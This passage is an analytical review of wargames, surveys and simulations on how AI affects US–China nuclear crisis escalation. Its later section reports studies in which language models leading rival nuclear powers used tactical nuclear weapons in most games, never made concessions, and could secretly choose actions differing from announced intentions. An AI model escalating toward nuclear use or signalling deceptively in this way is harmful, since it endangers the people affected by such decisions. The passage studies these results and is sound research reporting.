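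Early in the Iran war, Iranian drones and missiles struck at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley. The known-AI group had been wary of such attacks, partly because of the danger to civilians. Iran was evidently less cautious, but it has no nuclear weapons and was already under heavy attack, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what a nuclear power would do early in a crisis. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, published in May 2026, argues that the war has probably reinforced Beijing's view of data centres and space systems as important targets.

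The Pentagon plans to respond by building its own data centres. The largest will be on federal land beside military power plants, and the smallest will be portable units that troops can move and replace. Separating military computing from civilian networks should reduce the danger the players worried about, but an attack on the largest centres would then be an attack on a military site inside the United States.

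Attacks on the decision layer look riskier than they did in the game. Stanley praises Maven for giving the same picture to everyone from operators in the field to the president. An enemy that disabled it to slow down air strikes might also blind the president, who decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The military has a separate nuclear command system, but a president who had just lost the main view of the war would have good reason to fear a nuclear attack.

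### Limits on attacking algorithms

This leads to the third recommendation, which CSIS sums up as a move "from open skies to open algorithms". The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. CSIS suggests that counting weapons may come to matter less than agreeing to limit attacks on the decision and processing layers of a nuclear rival's battle network. Preparations for such an agreement would include unofficial talks and joint tabletop exercises, ideally before a crisis over Taiwan.

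The players' concerns about data centres and their wish for mutual understanding both support such a ban. But the known-AI group also wanted to disrupt Purple's decision systems because it hoped to slow the war down. A ban would rule out this move, which these players considered stabilizing. If they were wrong about its effects, the case for a ban is stronger, but their choice also shows that experienced officials would be tempted to break it.

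Verification would be difficult because a spy inside a command network may look the same as an attacker preparing to disable it. Openness is also riskier with algorithms than with bombers. An inspector can count bombers without making them less useful, but a rival that learns how a warning algorithm works may learn how to fool it. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposes a more modest exchange, in which one government would explain which of the other's AI systems worry it and why. The other could then correct its assumptions, and neither would have to hand over any code.

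Governments have so far concentrated on keeping humans in charge. In September 2024, a summit in Seoul produced a non-binding declaration calling for human control over all actions concerning nuclear weapons, but China did not sign it (Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024). Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024).

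The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the software that supplies the warnings and ranks the options, or attacks on that software. A US law for fiscal year 2025 also calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. In the CSIS games, humans made every decision, and the unknown-AI group still chose heavier strikes under a nuclear threat.

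Shortly before a September 2026 summit in Washington, American and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government could have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that the experts' dialogue helps inform official discussions, so it resembles the unofficial talks CSIS had in mind. At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to statements from both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Players in both CSIS groups had wanted this kind of direct contact, and an incident channel could help in the case the experts described if each side believes what the other tells it.

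In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this will work. The principle covers more than nuclear launch, but it does not limit attacks on a rival's algorithms.

Older forms of arms control have meanwhile weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and a conference in May to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. In a November paper, Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War treaties can be adapted to a world with three major nuclear powers. It sees more room for agreement on issues that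 involve both AI and nuclear weapons, and is starting a project to find measures that China and the United States might both accept.

"Algorithmic Stability" answers the objection that AI changes too quickly for diplomacy by arguing that the relevant speed is how fast militaries can absorb it, which is much slower. Maven, for example, started in 2017 and took years to reach its present form. But Stanley reports that Maven's use quadrupled during the Iran war and that the Pentagon's general AI platform already has 1.2 million users. Negotiators may therefore have less time than the technology's history suggests.

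## What other games, surveys and AI simulations found

Players in the CSIS games who did not know how good their rival's AI was chose heavier strikes. The largest comparable wargame, which had 20 times as many players, seems to have found the opposite. The teams with the most reason to worry were the most cautious about nuclear weapons, and the confident teams took the greatest risks.

### Hacking a nuclear command system

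Schneider and colleagues ran that game between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams. Most players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but some were students. Each team acted as the cabinet of Our State, which disputes a region with Other State, an equally strong nuclear power.

The experiment concerned the nuclear command system, the network through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order a launch. Some teams had a cyber exploit that would probably stop Other State from launching for an unknown length of time. Some learned that their own system had a vulnerability that would let Other State do the same to them. Teams were randomly assigned one, both or neither, and the briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical words.

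In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in the region and declares that it now rules there. In the second, Other State has invaded Our State and is considering a nuclear first strike. After each scenario, the team wrote a plan and each member answered a survey separately. Teams never saw how Other State would respond.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Hacked the rival's command system, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
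|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | About 30% (with the group below) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | About 30% (with the group above) | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, the percentages imply that about eight of the 50 teams with an exploit used them, while none of the 47 teams without one did. If exploits made no difference, a gap that large would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent amounts to about two teams and could easily be due to chance.

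Players on vulnerable teams mostly said that the vulnerability held them back, whereas many theorists had expected "use it or lose it" pressure to make such teams strike first. In teams with no exploit to offset the vulnerability, 60 per cent of players said so after the first scenario and 48 per cent after the second. Some doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work.

Their caution also created dangers. To make sure they could still retaliate, some teams automated the launch decision or handed it to lower-level commanders. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Other State had only hacked the command system. Under that order, a computer fault that looked like hacking could start a nuclear war.

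Exploits encouraged counterforce, meaning attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Of the 43 teams that described counterforce plans in the second scenario, 39 included hacking the command system, and 19 added attacks by other means, such as air strikes. Players often considered hacking less escalatory than bombing. They also trusted the exploit more than they feared the vulnerability, even though the two had matching descriptions. Nearly a third of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

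Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more effective than a real one would probably be. A real command system with enough backups would be hard to switch off. The game therefore shows what people do when they believe they have such a weapon, and leaders could mistakenly believe this.

### Whether the two games contradict each other

The two results can both be right. A team with a vulnerability doubted its own weapons, while the unknown-AI group had working weapons and doubted only its understanding of Purple. The outcomes also differ. The difference CSIS found was in how heavy the conventional strikes were, and a team that avoided nuclear weapons in the larger game could still bomb its rival. In the second scenario, 85 per cent of all teams ordered air attacks.

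The known-AI group also learned that Purple's AI was roughly equal to Green's, whereas an exploit gave a team an advantage over an otherwise equal rival. In bargaining theory, rivals can settle more easily when they know the balance between them, but a temporary advantage gives the side that holds it a reason to act soon. The players knew that their exploit might not last.

The larger game weakens the general claim that better information calms a crisis. Its evidence is also stronger than CSIS's, because 115 teams deliberated separately while the CSIS players sat in two rooms. If CSIS had told a third group that Green's AI was far ahead, that group might have struck harder than the other two.

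The results are discouraging for the CSIS proposal to limit attacks on a rival's decision systems. In the second scenario, almost every team that had an exploit and was vulnerable to the same attack still used the exploit. Schneider and colleagues recommend building networks with fewer central hubs and more backup routes, so that attackers have less reason to expect success. One advantage is that a government can do this alone.

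### Games in which the players have AI

Players in those two games did not control any AI. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave 214 national security experts an AI-enabled weapon to manage. The experts formed 48 teams that advised the president during a standoff near Taiwan between many small Chinese militia vessels and an American aircraft carrier with its escorts.

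Teams first set the rules for using the weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew was trained. The president then used the weapon regardless of what the team advised, and it misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia. Teams had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

China's posture significantly affected what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. With about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so accuracy may still have had a moderate effect. Even so, it is surprising that the weapon's accuracy had no detectable effect on how freely experts chose to use it.

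Whyte ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, according to Virginia Commonwealth University. He compared crises with no AI, with AI as a decision aid, and with AI that had authority to make decisions. When AI was in charge, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only an aid, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI. Whyte's design included a no-AI group, which CSIS lacked. His results suggest that how much authority an AI system has matters more than whether it is present.

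### How experts react to a rival's machines

Survey experiments lack the discussion and pressure of a game, but they give researchers more control. Each respondent reads a short scenario in which the researchers vary one detail at random, and other participants can't sway the answer.

Horowitz used this method with the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg on American national security experts. *Algorithms and Influence* (2022) reports that the experts were less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had. When an accident involving a rival's weapon killed American troops, they also thought retaliation was more warranted if the weapon used AI than if only humans were involved.

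This second result shows a danger that the CSIS games could not test, because all of Purple's attacks were deliberate. If a government's autonomous weapon kills foreign soldiers by mistake, blaming the software to calm the crisis could make matters worse with these experts, perhaps because they blame a state for choosing to rely on a machine.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked members of the UK parliament and the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

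This resembles throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, which makes a threat credible because the driver can no longer swerve. But the scenario told respondents that the threat was automated, and a real government would struggle to prove it. The result also depends on who makes the threat, since automation might strengthen deterrence for a state defending itself, but in this scenario it helped an aggressor keep its enemies away.

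### Cadets and the temptation to trust a machine

CSIS relies on human judgment to keep AI from starting a war, so it matters whether people exercise that judgment. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

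The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, similar to the cadets in age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of the advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures include trials where the advice was correct and this mistake was impossible. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate error rates of 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age and skill at the task.

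They tentatively attribute the difference to military education and training with AI. It could also arise because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common, or because the academy selects its students. Spotting aircraft is far simpler than judging whether a rival is about to attack.

Both groups were much more likely to make the opposite mistake, each rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This mistake can also be deadly. In 1988, the combat system aboard the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this and shot it down.

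Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to check targets proposed by the Lavender system. They think its use instead reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the risk came from the rules operators followed, and better training for them would not have solved the problem.

### What practitioners expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 practitioners and experts, carried out between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Most had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience, so they were broadly similar to the CSIS players. Asked how AI would affect the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 54 per cent said AI would increase the risk and 7 per cent said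 AI would reduce it. Another 27 per cent were uncertain, and 12 per cent gave other answers, mostly that the effect depends on how each side uses AI and which side is ahead.

Of nine or so military risks, respondents most often put AI accelerating decisions beyond what human commanders can control in their top three (62 per cent did). On nuclear weapons, they feared an accident more than an enemy's deliberate act, and 96 per cent wanted humans to make any decision to use the weapons.

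The survey records informed opinion, which helps show what officials may support but is weak evidence about what AI will do. The respondents were not a random sample, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the project. Respondents were also less sure how AI would reshape conflict overall, and the largest group, 32 per cent, said they did not know.

### Language models as leaders

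Another group of studies tests what language models, the systems behind chatbots, choose when they act as the leaders, whereas the CSIS games tested how people respond to a rival that has AI. These studies' results matter for deterrence if governments take advice from such models or let them act.

Lamparth and colleagues reran their Taiwan game with three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each simulating whole teams of experts. All three models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the human teams to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically.

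The simulated experts rarely disagreed with each other. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. Adding a list of the president's priorities to the briefing, with American lives first and avoiding escalation last, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play against each other instead of against a fixed scenario. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes randomly replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and only the side whose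 action was replaced knew it was an accident.

Every game included nuclear threats. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of accidents, after choosing options that were already extreme. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit.

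None of the three models made a concession in 329 turns, although the menu offered eight, from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices.

### Whether the game or the model causes escalation

Payne's design gives reasons for caution about these figures. Every game ended with a winner, most by knockout, and a model that was losing when time ran out had little to gain from restraint. He acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of those differences.

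*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers the most direct evidence for this objection. Its models played Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, and could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. At first the players also set their own goals, and they avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When Red was given new tactical nuclear weapons, the players still avoided war, and the demonstrations stopped. League and Dawson then instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons.

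They suggest that a game's objectives may cause the escalation. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie instead blame the models' training text, which contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about stepping back. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot decide between the two explanations. Both could be true, because a goal may give a model a reason to win while its training data supply mostly violent ways to do so.

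A better-designed game would not remove the problem, because real governments also have goals and deadlines. A model that is peaceful only when it has no goal would be a poor adviser in a crisis. Incentives also do not fully explain why the losing side never tried even a small concession to gain time.

The raw percentages from Payne's games and Schneider and colleagues' second scenario cannot show whether models are more aggressive than people, because each human team made one decision, while Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. Only 9 per cent of the human teams used nuclear weapons. But a player with a 9 per cent chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in 78 per cent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.91¹⁶), which is close to the models' record. Human teams would probably not behave like this, since a team that had refused once would be likely to refuse again.

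### Where the methods agree and clash

Studies of people and models suggest that the political situation matters more than a weapon's technical details. Lamparth and colleagues' human teams responded to China's posture but not noticeably to the accuracy of their own weapon. League and Dawson's models changed their behavior when Red received a goal, but not when it received new warheads. The cyber exploit is the main exception, probably because it offered a way to disarm the rival. By the same reasoning, AI that makes a military somewhat faster may matter less in a crisis than AI that appears to reveal where the rival's submarines are.

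Opinion surveys make AI look more dangerous than the games do. More than half of the practitioners surveyed expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely, but similar people in the CSIS games mostly made the same choices whatever they knew about a rival's AI. This is partly because the practitioners worried about speed and accidents, while the CSIS players had time to talk and faced only deliberate attacks. The experts' harsh reaction to a fatal AI accident suggests that leaving accidents out of a game makes a crisis look safer than it is.

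The evidence on uncertainty is also mixed, and the results differ by whose systems people doubted. In three studies, people doubted their own side's systems and were more cautious. Whyte's participants hesitated when AI was in charge, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts were reluctant to act on its analysis, and Schneider and colleagues' vulnerable teams held back from using nuclear weapons. Only CSIS tested doubt about a rival's systems, and its players responded with more force. If that result holds up in larger games, it would strengthen the case for Chatham House's proposal that governments correct each other's assumptions about their AI.
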